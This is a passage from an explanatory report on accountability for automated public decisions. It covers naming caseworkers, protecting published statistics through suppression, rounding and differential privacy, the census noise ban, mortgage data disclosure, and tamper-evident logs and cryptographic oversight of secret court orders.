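Later studies found better results. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, found that surgeons in Pennsylvania improved after learning how they compared with their peers. They responded about four times as strongly to this information as to the prospect of gaining or losing patients. In England, Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes*, compared bowel cancer surgery before and after publication of surgeons' results began in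 2013. Among patients having planned operations, deaths within 90 days fell from 2.8% to 2.1%. The predicted risk of death stayed at 2.7%, so surgeons had apparently not begun to avoid risky patients.

The English study had no comparison group, because publication began across the country at once, so deaths might have fallen anyway. Dranove and colleagues could compare results with other states, so their evidence about cause is stronger, but they studied the first years of a new scheme. The results may also differ because the studies covered different operations and used different methods of adjustment. Anyone who publishes figures on individuals should therefore check whether the mix of people those individuals serve has changed.

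At the benefits agency, caseworkers might respond to being named by passing awkward claims to colleagues. Assigning claims randomly and recording every transfer would make this difficult. But it could not stop a caseworker from ordering needless checks to keep her name from appearing beside a wrong payment.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Readers who see a figure beside a caseworker's name may hold her responsible for all of it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. In Elish's comparison, the operator takes the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

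One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Accounts that focus on the operators' mistakes leave out the engineers who designed a light that could not show the valve's real position.

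A benefits record could distort responsibility in the same way. Suppose District 2's manager orders staff to clear the backlog. The district's ten caseworkers paid six of 62 "check" claims unchecked in the quarter before the order and 15 of 62 in the quarter after. If their usual rate is 10%, chance would produce 15 or more only about once in a thousand quarters. But the average per caseworker rose only from 0.6 to 1.5, a change too small to notice in individual figures. If one of these payments turned out to be a large fraud, the record of that claim would contain the caseworker's name but not the manager's.

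To assign responsibility fairly, an investigator needs the manager's order, with its date and author, stored where a search for the affected cases will find it. The investigator also needs to know who set the threshold, what test results that person had seen, what earlier warnings there were about the model or the screen, and who received them. The number of claims assigned to the caseworker that day would show whether she could have reviewed them properly. She may still bear some responsibility if the records show that colleagues with the same workload opened the files and she did not.

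### Names, offices or supervisors

| Who sees what | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public sees named individuals | Large differences between people with many similar cases | Harassment, and false outliers where caseloads are small |
| Public sees offices | Effects of local managers and instructions | Hides differences within an office |
| Supervisors see individuals | Whose files to read and who needs training | Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone acts on it |

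Publishing rates by name is easiest to defend for judges who sit alone, decide hundreds of cases and already sign public rulings. TRAC's minimum of 100 decisions is sensible, though showing uncertainty intervals beside the rates would help. The benefits agency's caseworkers have less power and too few cases for a yearly comparison, so publishing their names would expose them to harassment, and the differences claimants saw between them would mostly be due to chance.

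The agency should instead publish figures by district and name the senior officials who set the threshold and run each district. It can also publish how much its caseworkers differ without identifying any of them. If all 40 caseworkers had the same 10% override rate, the number of "check" labels each overrode in a year would have a standard deviation of about 1.5. A standard deviation of 2.5 would be too large for chance to plausibly explain, and would imply that the caseworkers' true rates had a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. Claimants would then know that the choice of caseworker matters, even though nobody could reliably say which caseworkers were lenient.

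Figures on individual officials can still be useful inside the agency. Kellogg Insight describes researchers who showed federal judges how differently courts treated requests to waive court fees, and the judges were interested in using the data to improve. The surgeons in Kolstad's study also responded to comparison with their peers. The agency could show each caseworker her own position on the funnel plot, and have a supervisor read a sample of files from anyone outside the lines before drawing conclusions. The agency's auditors need the same figures, because the supervisor may have given the order to clear the backlog.

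## Keeping cases from being identified in published figures

If the benefits agency publishes its overrides by district, its caseworkers stay anonymous. But this splits the 100 lenient overrides into four smaller groups, and a small group can expose a claimant. Suppose the agency withholds any figure from one to four in its first draft.

| District | "Check" claims paid unchecked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41 |
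| 2 | 37 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | Withheld |
| Total | 100 |

Anyone can subtract 41, 37 and 19 from 100 and find that the withheld figure is 3.

Publishing the number 3 does harm only when a reader can connect one of the three people to a second fact. The agency audited all 100 lenient overrides and found 15 errors. Suppose it also published those errors by district, and District 4 had three errors in three claims. If a claimant there had told her landlord that the software flagged her claim but the caseworker paid it anyway, the landlord would now know that her claim contained an error.

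If a published table shows that a district had two overrides and one error, each of the two claimants could work out the other's result from her own. In a group of three, two claimants who shared their results could work out the third's. Agencies therefore set minimum group sizes, such as five or ten, although the exact number is a convention.

### Recovering a withheld figure

To stop the subtraction, the agency could also withhold District 3's figure, which is called *secondary suppression*. Readers could still work out that the two hidden figures add up to 22. If they also know that the agency withholds figures under five but publishes zeros, they can tell that one figure is between 1 and 4 and the other between 18 and 21. A reader who remembers which district was low last year can probably tell which district has the smaller figure, and so knows it to within a few cases.

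A second column can undo the protection completely. Suppose the agency also publishes harsher overrides and the total for each district.

| District | Lenient | Harsher | All overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 52 | 93 |
| 2 | 37 | 48 | 85 |
| 3 | Withheld | 43 | 62 |
| 4 | Withheld | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 180 | 280 |

District 4 had 40 overrides, of which 37 were harsher, so 3 were lenient. To hide the 3, the agency would also have to withhold the 43 and the 37, and readers would lose four figures because one was small. Software can search a set of tables for the fewest extra figures to withhold, but it can only account for those tables. If readers learn from a press release that District 3 spared 7.6% of the 250 claimants the model flagged there, they can recover the 19 and then the 3.

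*Differencing*, or subtracting one published total from another, also works between successive reports. Suppose the agency's provisional page shows 23 tribunal appeals decided and 12 won, and its later final page shows 24 decided and 12 won. All four figures are well above any minimum, but subtracting them shows that one appeal was decided between the two pages and that the claimant lost. Anyone who knew that she was still waiting for her hearing when the provisional page came out now knows the result.

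### When everyone in a group has the same result

A minimum group size offers no protection if everyone in the group had the same result. Suppose caseworkers checked claims from 60 people who work at one warehouse, and all 60 claims contained an error because the warehouse had misreported the workers' hours. If the agency published a table of results by employer, anyone who knew that a colleague's claim had been checked would know that it contained an error. The same would be true with 600 people. A result of 59 out of 60 would be almost as revealing. A zero, such as no successful reviews among the 60, would also be revealing.

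The agency therefore has to check for percentages close to 0 or 100 as well as small counts. It could combine the warehouse's figures with those of other employers, or it could leave out the table and report that one employer had misreported its workers' hours. The second option would be more useful to the public and would correctly place the blame on the employer.

### Merging and rounding

If the agency merges Districts 3 and 4, readers see 22 lenient overrides among 500 flagged claims. They can't work out that 3 of those were in District 4 unless another table separates the two districts. But merging also hides the table's most important finding, that District 4's caseworkers spared about 1% of the people the model flagged while District 1's spared 16%. Both rates fall outside the 6–14% range that chance would usually produce if every district had a true rate of 10%. Claimants in District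 4 would lose the evidence that their office treats them more harshly than other offices treat their claimants.

The agency could merge years instead of districts. At three overrides a year, District 4's total would pass a minimum of five in the second year and a minimum of ten in the fourth. Readers would have to wait, though, and by then the agency might have changed the model.

Rounding to the nearest five keeps the contrast between districts. The table would show 40, 35, 20 and 5, and a reader would know only that District 4's true figure lies between 3 and 7. Rounding can still sometimes reveal exact figures. If a table shows 5 for each of its four districts and a total of 10, each true figure is at least 3 and the true total is at most 12, so all four must be exactly 3.

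*Random rounding* makes this much less likely. The software rounds 3 up to 5 with a probability of three-fifths and down to 0 with a probability of two-fifths, so the published figure is 3 on average. A published 5 could mean any true figure from 1 to 9. The agency must store the result and reuse it wherever the figure appears. If it rounded the figure again for every report, a reader could compare ten reports and estimate the true figure from the share of fives.

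### Differential privacy

All these methods require the agency to guess what readers already know. *Differential privacy*, a mathematical definition from 2006, removes most of the guesswork by limiting how much any one person's data can affect what the agency publishes. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains the definition. NIST issued the final version in March 2025.

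Let *M* be a procedure that turns records into published figures partly at random. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of records that differ only in one person's data. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any published result can be with a claimant's data than without them. The limit is a factor of about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 1.1 when ε is 0.1. Suppose a landlord thinks there is a 50% chance that his tenant's case is among the overrides. A table published with ε at 0.1 could raise his estimate to 52% at most. With ε at 1 it could reach 73%, and with ε at 10 it could exceed 99.99%.

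The usual way to meet the definition for a count is the *Laplace mechanism*. It adds a random number *x*, positive or negative, drawn from a distribution that peaks at zero. If one person can change the count by at most one, the density of the distribution is

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|*x*|)

Suppose District 4's count is 3 with a particular claimant and 2 without her. The chance of publishing a figure close to *y* is proportional to e^(−ε|*y* − 3|) with her and e^(−ε|*y* − 2|) without her. The distances from *y* to 3 and to 2 differ by at most 1, so neither chance is more than e^ε times the other.

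The noise exceeds *t* with probability e^(−ε*t*). Setting this to 5% gives *t* = ln 20 / ε, or about 3/ε. The published figure is therefore within about 3 of the true value 95% of the time when ε is 1, and within about 30 when ε is 0.1.

| True count | Usual range, ε = 1 | Usual range, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 180 harsher overrides, whole agency | 177 to 183 | 150 to 210 |
| 41 lenient overrides, District 1 | 38 to 44 | 11 to 71 |
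| 3 lenient overrides, District 4 | 0 to 6 | −27 to 33 |

An error of 3 is harmless in a count of 180 but makes a count of 3 useless, because a reader cannot tell whether District 4 spared nobody or six people. Comparisons are more robust because, as Near and Darais point out, an inaccurate statistic can still show a large difference between two groups. With ε at 1, District 4 would almost never appear to have more lenient overrides than District 3, whose true count is 19. With ε at 0.1, this would happen about 18% of the time.

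The mechanism adds the same amount of noise to a count of 20 as to a count of 20 million, so relative errors are largest for small groups. Near and Darais give the example of a Massachusetts census district where, with ε at 1, the margin of error for the count of American Indians was larger than their population. Adjusting the noisy counts can add further error. For example, if the agency replaced negative counts with zero, 100 offices that had no overrides would appear to have about 50 in total when ε is 1.

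### Whom the noise protects

The calculation assumed that each claimant appears once. If a claimant can file four claims a year, removing her data could lower a count by four, so the noise has to be four times as wide. Protecting each claim separately needs less noise, but someone could then learn that the model had flagged her repeatedly, even though no single flag was visible. Near and Darais recommend protecting the whole person by default, and compare the weaker version to taxi data that hide each trip but reveal where a regular passenger lives.

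Protecting caseworkers in the same way would need far more noise. A caseworker sees about 25 "check" labels a year, so her decisions could change the count of lenient overrides by about 25. With ε at 1, the published figure would be within about 75 of the true total, which is useless if that total is 100. Restricting who can see individual caseworkers' figures protects the caseworkers better.

Differential privacy does not solve the warehouse problem either. With noise added, the table might show 58 errors among 61 claims, and readers would still conclude that a colleague's checked claim probably contained an error. They would conclude the same if her data were missing, so this is not a breach of her privacy under the definition of differential privacy. She may reasonably disagree, and the agency should still leave out that line or merge it with another.

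Outsiders also cannot tell whether the agency drew the noise at random or chose a convenient number, so auditors need a way to check the draw.

### How repeated releases add up

Each additional figure published about the same people reveals a little more about them. With differential privacy, adding the ε values of separate releases gives an upper limit on the total privacy loss. Near and Darais give the example of ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each, which add up to 1. Many organisations call this total a *privacy budget*.

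If the agency published District 4's yearly figure every month, with fresh noise and ε at 1 each time, the total ε for the year would be 12. A reader who averaged the 12 figures and rounded the result would recover the true count nearly four times in five. If the agency added noise once and published the same noisy figure every month, the total ε would stay at 1.

Breaking a count down by district adds no privacy loss if each claimant belongs to only one district, because her data affect only one of the four figures. Breakdowns by age, nationality and type of claim do add to the loss, because the same claimant appears in all of them. If the agency wanted ten breakdowns within a yearly total of 1, each could have only 0.1, and the error of 30 would make most of the district figures useless. It would do better to choose the two or three breakdowns needed to answer the most important questions.

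The agency could still publish its national totals without noise. According to Near and Darais, this does not weaken the protection of the noisy figures. But the noise does not protect the exact totals, so the agency has to judge their risk separately. It may also adjust the district figures to add up to the exact total of 100, because processing noisy figures without going back to the records does not weaken the guarantee.

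There is no agreed value for ε. Near and Darais report a consensus that values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases, but many real systems use values as high as 20. Experiments have found that the higher values do not always protect people. When an agency advertises "differential privacy", readers can't judge how strong the protection is unless the agency states its ε and whether the guarantee covers each person or only each claim.

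### The dispute over the US census

The US Census Bureau is legally required to keep people anonymous. For the 2020 census, it used differential privacy, adding noise to the detailed local figures that states use to draw voting districts. It added none to the state totals that determine how many seats each state has in Congress, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

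In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise from all the bureau's statistics. The order, reproduced in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* by the privacy researcher Desfontaines, makes "coarsening" (merging into broader categories) the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort.

Senator Jim Banks wrongly claimed, in one argument for a ban, that the 2020 method gave Democrats extra seats in Congress. The number of seats depends on the state totals, which had no noise. The population researcher Steven Ruggles makes the same point in Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*.

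A department spokesperson said the reason was that "indiscriminate" noise had damaged confidence in the statistics, though she did not respond when asked for examples. Losing the public's trust would be a serious problem for a statistical agency even if its mathematics were sound. Noise does make figures for small places less accurate, and Near and Darais warn that people may reject noisy results just because they know about the noise or see a negative count.

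But the ban may also leave some small places without published data. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University told the US public broadcaster NPR, in an article republished by MTPR, that some counties have only a couple of hundred people and that the Census Bureau might no longer be able to publish their data. John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, expects coarsening to reduce the detail drastically and thinks most political mapmakers would find the result unusable. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that bureau officials later conceded they would have to stop publishing some data sets. One of the officials said that small groups are the hardest to protect and that the protection also harms them most.

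The older methods are also unlikely to be safer. Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Census Bureau, told the same outlet that outsiders can often reverse suppression and coarsening, and that this had motivated much of the early research on differential privacy. The benefits agency's first draft shows how easily this happens with only four districts, and the Census Bureau publishes vastly more figures, which overlap in more ways.

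The ban therefore seems to do small communities more harm than good, because a reader can allow for noise of a known size, but nobody can recover a county's figures from a total that includes its neighbours. A later administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census. Given the dispute, if the benefits agency uses noise, it should explain the method before the first figures appear and make clear which totals are exact.

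### The mortgage data

American mortgage data carry a greater risk than any table, because the published file has a line for every application. People in such a file can be identified even without their names. Near and Darais recount how Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous medical records in 1997. She matched sex, postcode and date of birth with the public voter register. Sweeney also found that these three facts single out 87% of Americans.

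A similar match works for mortgages. Public property records often name the borrower and show the lender, address and loan amount. The mortgage file shows the lender, loan amount and census tract (a small neighbourhood). If only one entry in the file matches the property record, anyone can link the borrower's name to her income, her race and the reason for any refusal.

CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019), guidance the bureau released in December 2018, discusses two findings on how often attempts to identify borrowers would succeed. In 2005, Federal Reserve researchers found that more than 90% of a year's loan records had a unique combination of lender, census tract and loan amount. In 2017, the economist Anthony Yezer matched the 2014 data with public records for one lender's borrowers in a single tract and identified 72% of them. He had chosen a tract where he thought the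 risk was lower than elsewhere in the county.

Industry groups cited Yezer's paper for a broader claim that over 80% of loans were identifiable, but the CFPB could not tell which research supported that figure. The 72% comes from one lender in one tract, so it shows that the attack works but is weak evidence of the national rate. Both studies used loan amounts to the nearest $1,000, which are easier to match than the more coarsely rounded amounts the bureau publishes now. The bureau added that it knew of nobody who had identified borrowers for a harmful purpose since loan-level publication began in 1991. This is only partly reassuring, because a fraudster who had done so would be unlikely to disclose it.

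### A two-part test

Under the CFPB's test, a file threatens applicants' privacy only if it meets two conditions:

1. At least one field, or a combination of fields, substantially helps someone to identify an applicant.
2. At least one field, or a combination, reveals something about her that is not already public and may be harmful or sensitive.

If the file meets both conditions, the CFPB weighs the risk against how much publication would serve the law's purposes, such as detecting discrimination, and then decides field by field.

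| Field | What the CFPB publishes | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lender and census tract | Exact | They help identification, but the data would be of little use without them |
| Income, decision, reason for refusal | Exact, except free text | They are sensitive, but needed to detect discrimination |
| Loan amount and property value | Midpoint of a $10,000 band | Exact values match public records |
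| Age | Ten-year bands, then "over 74" | Exact age is sensitive, and few applicants are very old |
| Ratio of debt to income | Exact from 36% to under 50%, bands elsewhere | Lenders' cut-offs fall in this range |
| Address, dates, loan number, loan officer's number | Nothing | They identify the loan |
| Credit score and automated underwriting result | Nothing | They are sensitive |
| Free-text entries | Nothing | They could contain anything |

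The CFPB's treatment of the debt ratio is worth copying because it kept the exact figures where analysts need them to compare similar applicants, and hid the very high ratios that might attract people selling fraudulent debt relief. Publishing who handled a case can also reveal whose case it was. The loan officer's number, for example, appears on mortgage documents that many places publish with the borrower's name. A table by caseworker would have the same weakness if the benefits agency's letters name the caseworker.

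Readers can also combine fields to narrow the ranges that protect privacy. Suppose the file gives a property value of $255,000, meaning between $250,000 and $260,000, and a loan of 75% of that value. The loan must then be between $187,500 and $195,000. If the file shows the loan as $195,000, meaning between $190,000 and $200,000, the reader can narrow it to between $190,000 and $195,000, half the published range. The CFPB knowingly accepted this problem, partly because the published ratio includes any other debts on the property, so an outsider cannot be sure that this calculation is valid. It also publishes whether an applicant is 62 or over, which splits the band from 55 to 64 in two. It decided that being able to detect unfair treatment of older borrowers justified the small loss of privacy.

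The CFPB missed at least one problem until an industry commenter pointed it out. Its original proposal, *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2017), did not list the number of homes in an apartment building among the fields to modify. The commenter objected that this number can identify a building. The CFPB found the numbers on property websites and in public records, and switched to publishing ranges instead of exact numbers.

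### The case for publishing the recommendation

The most important omission for accountability is the automated underwriting result, which is the system's recommendation. Without it, outsiders can see that a lender refused an applicant but not whether the lender overrode the software to do so. Researchers in the mortgage study described earlier could check this because they had access to the confidential file.

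The CFPB reasoned that an unfavourable result would reflect badly on the applicant's ability or willingness to pay. It could embarrass her if somebody identified her, and dishonest firms could use it to find vulnerable customers. The owners of the underwriting systems also supported withholding the results, because they feared that competitors could use them to work out how the systems were designed.

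A group of consumer advocates opposed the decision. They argued that the result helps show whether lenders treat similar borrowers differently because of race, sex or age, and that a code such as "ineligible" reflects no worse on an applicant than a refusal, which the file already contains. An industry commenter agreed that the field should be public, arguing that no other public database contains the result and that nobody could use it to match names.

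The advocates' second point is strong for people whom lenders refused, but weaker for a borrower who got her loan despite an unfavourable result, because that result is the most negative information about her in the file. The industry commenter's point does not answer the objection, because an attacker would identify her from the lender, the tract and the loan amount, and then read the result.

The advocates had also proposed ways to publish more about credit scores without printing them. The CFPB rejected publishing each applicant's position in the year's distribution, because a low position is as sensitive as a low score, but said it would consider publishing scores by tract and lender. The advocates also wanted it to publish a hash of each address, so that researchers could detect lenders who repeatedly push the same homeowner to refinance. The CFPB replied that if the hash stayed the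 same from year to year, anyone who identified one loan could find all the others on that property.

Totals would probably have been the best way to publish the underwriting result as well. For each large lender, the CFPB could have published how many applicants of each race the software had approved and the lender had refused, and the reverse. Readers would have learned the override rates without seeing any applicant's result. The table would have needed the same protection for small groups as the benefits agency's. The CFPB did not settle whether to give researchers controlled access to the full file. Some in the industry opposed such access because the data could be misused or leaked.

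### A procedure for each table

The benefits agency could take the following steps before it publishes any breakdown.

1. **State the question the table answers.** If nobody needs errors by employer, leave that table out.
2. **List what is already public.** Include earlier reports, press releases, answers to MPs and information requests, and figures due to appear later.
3. **Apply the two-part test.** Ask whether a neighbour, employer or fellow claimant could tell who is in a group, and whether the table would then reveal something new and harmful about her. If the answer to either question is no, publish the exact figure.
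4. **Look for uniform results.** Check for groups of any size in which everyone, or nearly everyone, had the same result.
5. **Choose the method that preserves the comparison.** Merge categories if the difference between them doesn't matter. If it does, use rounding or noise. Withhold figures only when neither would leave anything useful.
6. **Attack the table.** Ask someone who did not prepare it to work out the lowest and highest possible value of every protected figure, using everything on the list from step 2. If a range is too narrow, return to step 5.
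7. **Keep a log of the release.** Record the method, the stored random results and any ε used, so that next year's table does not undo this year's protection.

The agency would publish the exact total of 100 lenient overrides and randomly rounded figures for the four districts. It would publish the audit's 15 errors only for the whole agency. It would round District 4's figure of 3 because it cannot be sure that it will never have to answer a further question about those three claimants, and readers lose very little from the rounding here. The exact figure arguably passes the test in step 3, since it reveals nothing else about the claimants.

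Random rounding is also easier to explain to the public than differential privacy, and it is probably sufficient for one small table a year. If the agency later built a website where visitors could request any breakdown, nobody could test every combination in advance. The agency should then use differential privacy with a fixed total ε for the year, and the website should refuse further requests once visitors have used up that total.

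## Letting outsiders check the records and the figures

The benefits agency keeps the case records and publishes the figures based on them, so it could alter either. Suppose the model labeled a claim "pay", but a caseworker ordered a check, which found nothing wrong, and the claimant was evicted while she waited for her money. A manager could change the stored label to "check", and the delay would look like the model's fault. Or the agency could leave the records alone and report that 14 people had waited more than a month when 41 had. Outsiders can detect changed records with cryptography that takes little computing power, but to find out whether a record was true when somebody entered it, they usually have to read the case file.

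### From a hash to a published root

If the agency gave an outsider each record's hash (the short code described earlier) on the day it created the record, the manager could not change the label unnoticed. But the outsider would have to store 10,000 codes a year.

In a *hash chain*, the agency computes each new code from the new record and the previous code, so the latest code depends on every record so far. The agency needs to publish only the latest code. The manager could change the label and recompute the whole chain in under a second, but the chain would no longer end in the published code.

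Checking a single record in a chain takes a lot of work. Claim 04417, decided on 3 March, might be the 1,700th record of the year. An auditor who wanted to confirm in December that it was still there unchanged would have to recompute about 8,300 later codes. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that a chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event is in a log of 80 million. Their prototype, which arranges the codes in a tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

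The tree is called a *Merkle tree*, and transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with four records. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the codes of records 1 and 2 into a joint code and does the same for records 3 and 4. Hashing the two joint codes together gives the *root*. To prove that record 1 is included, the operator shows an auditor that record, the code of record 2 and the joint code of records 3 and 4. The auditor can compute the root from these and compare it with the published one.

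Each extra code in a proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Thirteen codes are enough for 2¹³ = 8,192 records and 14 for 2¹⁴ = 16,384, so the agency needs 14 to prove that one record is among its 10,000. At 32 bytes each, the 14 codes take up 448 bytes.

The agency should publish a new root every evening. Crosby and Wallach's tree also allows a short proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's records, unchanged and in the same order. Without this proof, the agency could publish a valid root every day and still rewrite old records.

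### Outside witnesses

The agency could replace an old root on its website, or give an auditor one root and a claimant's lawyer another. A *witness* is an outside body that makes this difficult. Before signing each new root, it checks that the log has only grown since the last root it saw. The specification *tlog cosignature* recommends that readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

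Suppose the agency has five witnesses, including a university, the national audit office and a claimants' charity, and readers accept a root only if four of them have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. Witnessing takes little work and raises few privacy concerns, because witnesses see codes but no records.

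For the same reason, witnesses cannot judge whether the records are true, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* points out. Somebody else also has to examine the log because, as Crosby and Wallach note, tampering goes undetected if nobody does. *Transparency Logs*, also from transparency.dev, warns that people often do some of the necessary checks and assume they have done them all. Lavagnino's *What Makes a Log Transparent?* (2026) likewise presents these logs, which already help to secure software updates, as a way to detect problems so that users can respond.

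### False, missing and late records

A log does not show whether a record is true. If a caseworker writes that she read a payslip she never opened, the 14 codes will prove only that she wrote it and when. Knowing when helps with the explanations written afterwards that Brandes distrusts. Because the roots are published, the agency cannot write a reason after an appeal arrives and pass it off as part of the original record.

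If nobody logs a decision, there is no code to check. Receipts help with this problem, as they do in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a log issues a signed timestamp for each certificate. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and failure to provide it is evidence against the log's operator. The agency could print a similar signed receipt on each decision letter.

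But an agency that wanted to hide a decision could also withhold the receipt. An auditor therefore needs a list that the agency doesn't control, such as the bank's record of payments. If the bank paid 60 claims that don't appear in the log, the auditor knows which decisions to ask about.

A decision can also take effect before its record is safely stored, and the record can then be lost. Software often reports data as saved while they are still in temporary memory. If the power fails at that moment, a payment may already have gone out, but its record is lost. Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that no cryptography can fix this, because a system has to either wait for the disk or accept the risk. His prototype issues a signed receipt stating whether the disk has confirmed the record.

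On a laptop-class processor, waiting raised the prototype's median time per decision from 0.14 milliseconds to 16 milliseconds and cut its capacity from about 27,000 decisions a second to about 240. These results come from one machine applying one simple rule. Beshane built this version after the released prototype of an earlier version failed to reproduce the performance he had published.

The benefits agency can easily tolerate the delay, since 16 milliseconds for each of 10,000 claims adds up to less than three minutes a year. It should store each record before paying the claim. If the payment then fails, the agency can add a correction to the log, but a payment without a record may never be discovered. A confirmed write doesn't protect against a broken disk or an operator who restores an older copy of the whole log, so the agency also needs backups and witnesses.

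### Deleting a record without breaking the log

The agency has to delete most records after 20 months, but removing one from the tree would change the root. To avoid this, it can put a *commitment* in the tree instead of the record. To make one, the agency adds a long random number, called a salt, to the record and hashes the two together. The resulting code doesn't reveal the record, but it would no longer match if the record were changed. The agency can later "open" the commitment by showing the record and the salt.

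The salt matters because a computer can quickly guess what a plain hash hides, as with the payslip amounts earlier. With a salt of 256 random bits, it would also have to guess the salt, which is impossible in practice.

When claim 04417 reaches its deletion date, the agency deletes the record and every copy of the salt, including those in backups, but keeps the 32-byte code. The root stays the same, and proofs for other claims still work. If the agency makes separate commitments for the payslip and the short entry, it can delete the payslip early and keep the entry. A claimant who received a copy of the record and the salt can still prove what the record contained.

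A dishonest manager might delete an awkward record too soon. Crosby and Wallach describe a tree that can be used to prove this hasn't happened. For instance, each record could carry its deletion date, and each branch could carry the latest deletion date of any record on it. An outsider could then confirm that every record on a removed branch had expired.

The leftover code may still count as personal data under the GDPR. The GDPR does not apply to information that nobody can link to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Without the salt, the code is effectively a random number, so the agency has a good argument that it is anonymous. But data are still personal if someone can use other information to link them to a person. If the code also appears on the claimant's receipt, or if another file shows which claim had position 1,700 in the log, a regulator could conclude that the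 agency still holds an entry about her.

The agency can reduce the risk by deleting the index that connects positions to claims and publishing only the roots. Each root covers thousands of people, so it is much harder to connect to any one of them. The agency could also use a type of commitment, such as Pedersen's, that hides its content even from someone with unlimited computing power. It should consult the data protection regulator before it starts, because it cannot withdraw roots that witnesses have already copied.

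### Secret surveillance orders

Sometimes no outsider is allowed to see the files. In the United States, police can obtain a court order requiring a technology company to hand over a suspect's data. The court usually seals the order, and the company is often not allowed to tell the suspect. In 2016 American law enforcement agencies sent Google 27,850 requests for data, covering 57,392 accounts. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget to unseal many orders, so secrecy meant to be temporary becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order, listing facts such as the suspected crime and the date the secrecy ends.

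Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a cryptographic version. Courts, police and companies all post to a public log that nobody can edit:

1. The judge approves an order and posts a commitment to it, with at least the date on which the secrecy ends.
2. The police send their demand to the company. They post a commitment to the demand and a proof that it matches a judge's order.
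3. The company supplies the data and posts its own commitment, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. When the secrecy ends, anyone can ask the court to open the commitment. If the court agrees, the public can verify that the document is the original. If it refuses, the refusal is public.

The proofs in steps 2 and 3 are *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the judge and the police have each committed to a suspect's email address. The police run a calculation on both addresses and both salts, which confirms that they produce the two posted codes and that the addresses are the same. The police then publish a short proof that the calculation succeeded, which a reader can check without seeing the address.

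The paper mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 and accused of forging judges' signatures to spy on a love interest. Under this design, a forger could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge would have posted a matching order.

A proof that points to one order might reveal which judge approved it and when. The researchers therefore also built a proof that shows the demand matches one of up to 1,000 orders without revealing which one.

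#### Adding up without pooling

The public also needs totals, such as how many orders the courts issued against Google, but courts may not want to show one another their figures. The design solves this with *secret sharing*. Suppose one judge issued seven orders and another issued four, and three higher courts help add them up. Each judge splits her number into three random-looking shares that add up to it.

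| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 7 orders | 58 | −93 | 42 | 7 |
| Judge with 4 orders | −20 | 71 | −47 | 4 |
| Court's subtotal | 38 | −22 | −5 | **11** |

Each court sees one share from each judge and publishes only its subtotal. The subtotals add up to 11, the correct total. Real systems draw the shares from a fixed range of numbers that wraps around at the end, so a single share reveals nothing. The design uses the 12 regional courts of appeals, and the judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one of the 12 is not compromised. With a more complicated calculation, the courts can also count how many judges issued more than ten orders.

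#### Performance and use

Frankle and colleagues wanted the system to work for about 1,000 federal judges.

| Task | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Total, with every judge taking part throughout | 300 judges | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Total, through the 12 appeal courts | 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |
| Creating a proof | One demand | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that two hidden values match | One proof | A few milliseconds |
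| Checking a match with one of 1,000 orders | One proof | About a third of a second |

Counting how many judges exceeded a limit took much longer, up to tens of minutes for large groups, which would be acceptable for a report published once or twice a year. The tests used random data and simulated all the courts on one computer, and the 20 seconds excludes the time judges would need to send their shares. The researchers showed that the computation is fast enough, but not that hundreds of courthouses could run it.

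The software also did less than the full design. It could prove that two hidden values matched, but proving that a company had supplied nothing beyond the order would need further work. The proofs depend on a one-time setup with secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so the researchers wanted several respected institutions to carry out the setup together.

Frankle and colleagues concede that no technology can make people log what really happened. If the police send a company a different demand from the one they posted, the company can report them. If the two collude, they can post nothing or post consistent lies. Frankle and colleagues would then rely on a judge to ask for the log entries when the data are presented as evidence in a trial, but many investigations never lead to one.

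No court is publicly known to have used the system. According to MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*, the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges in August 2018, and Judge Smith hoped court administrators would take up the idea. The project's page, *AUDIT* (2018), lists only the paper.

#### What the benefits agency could borrow

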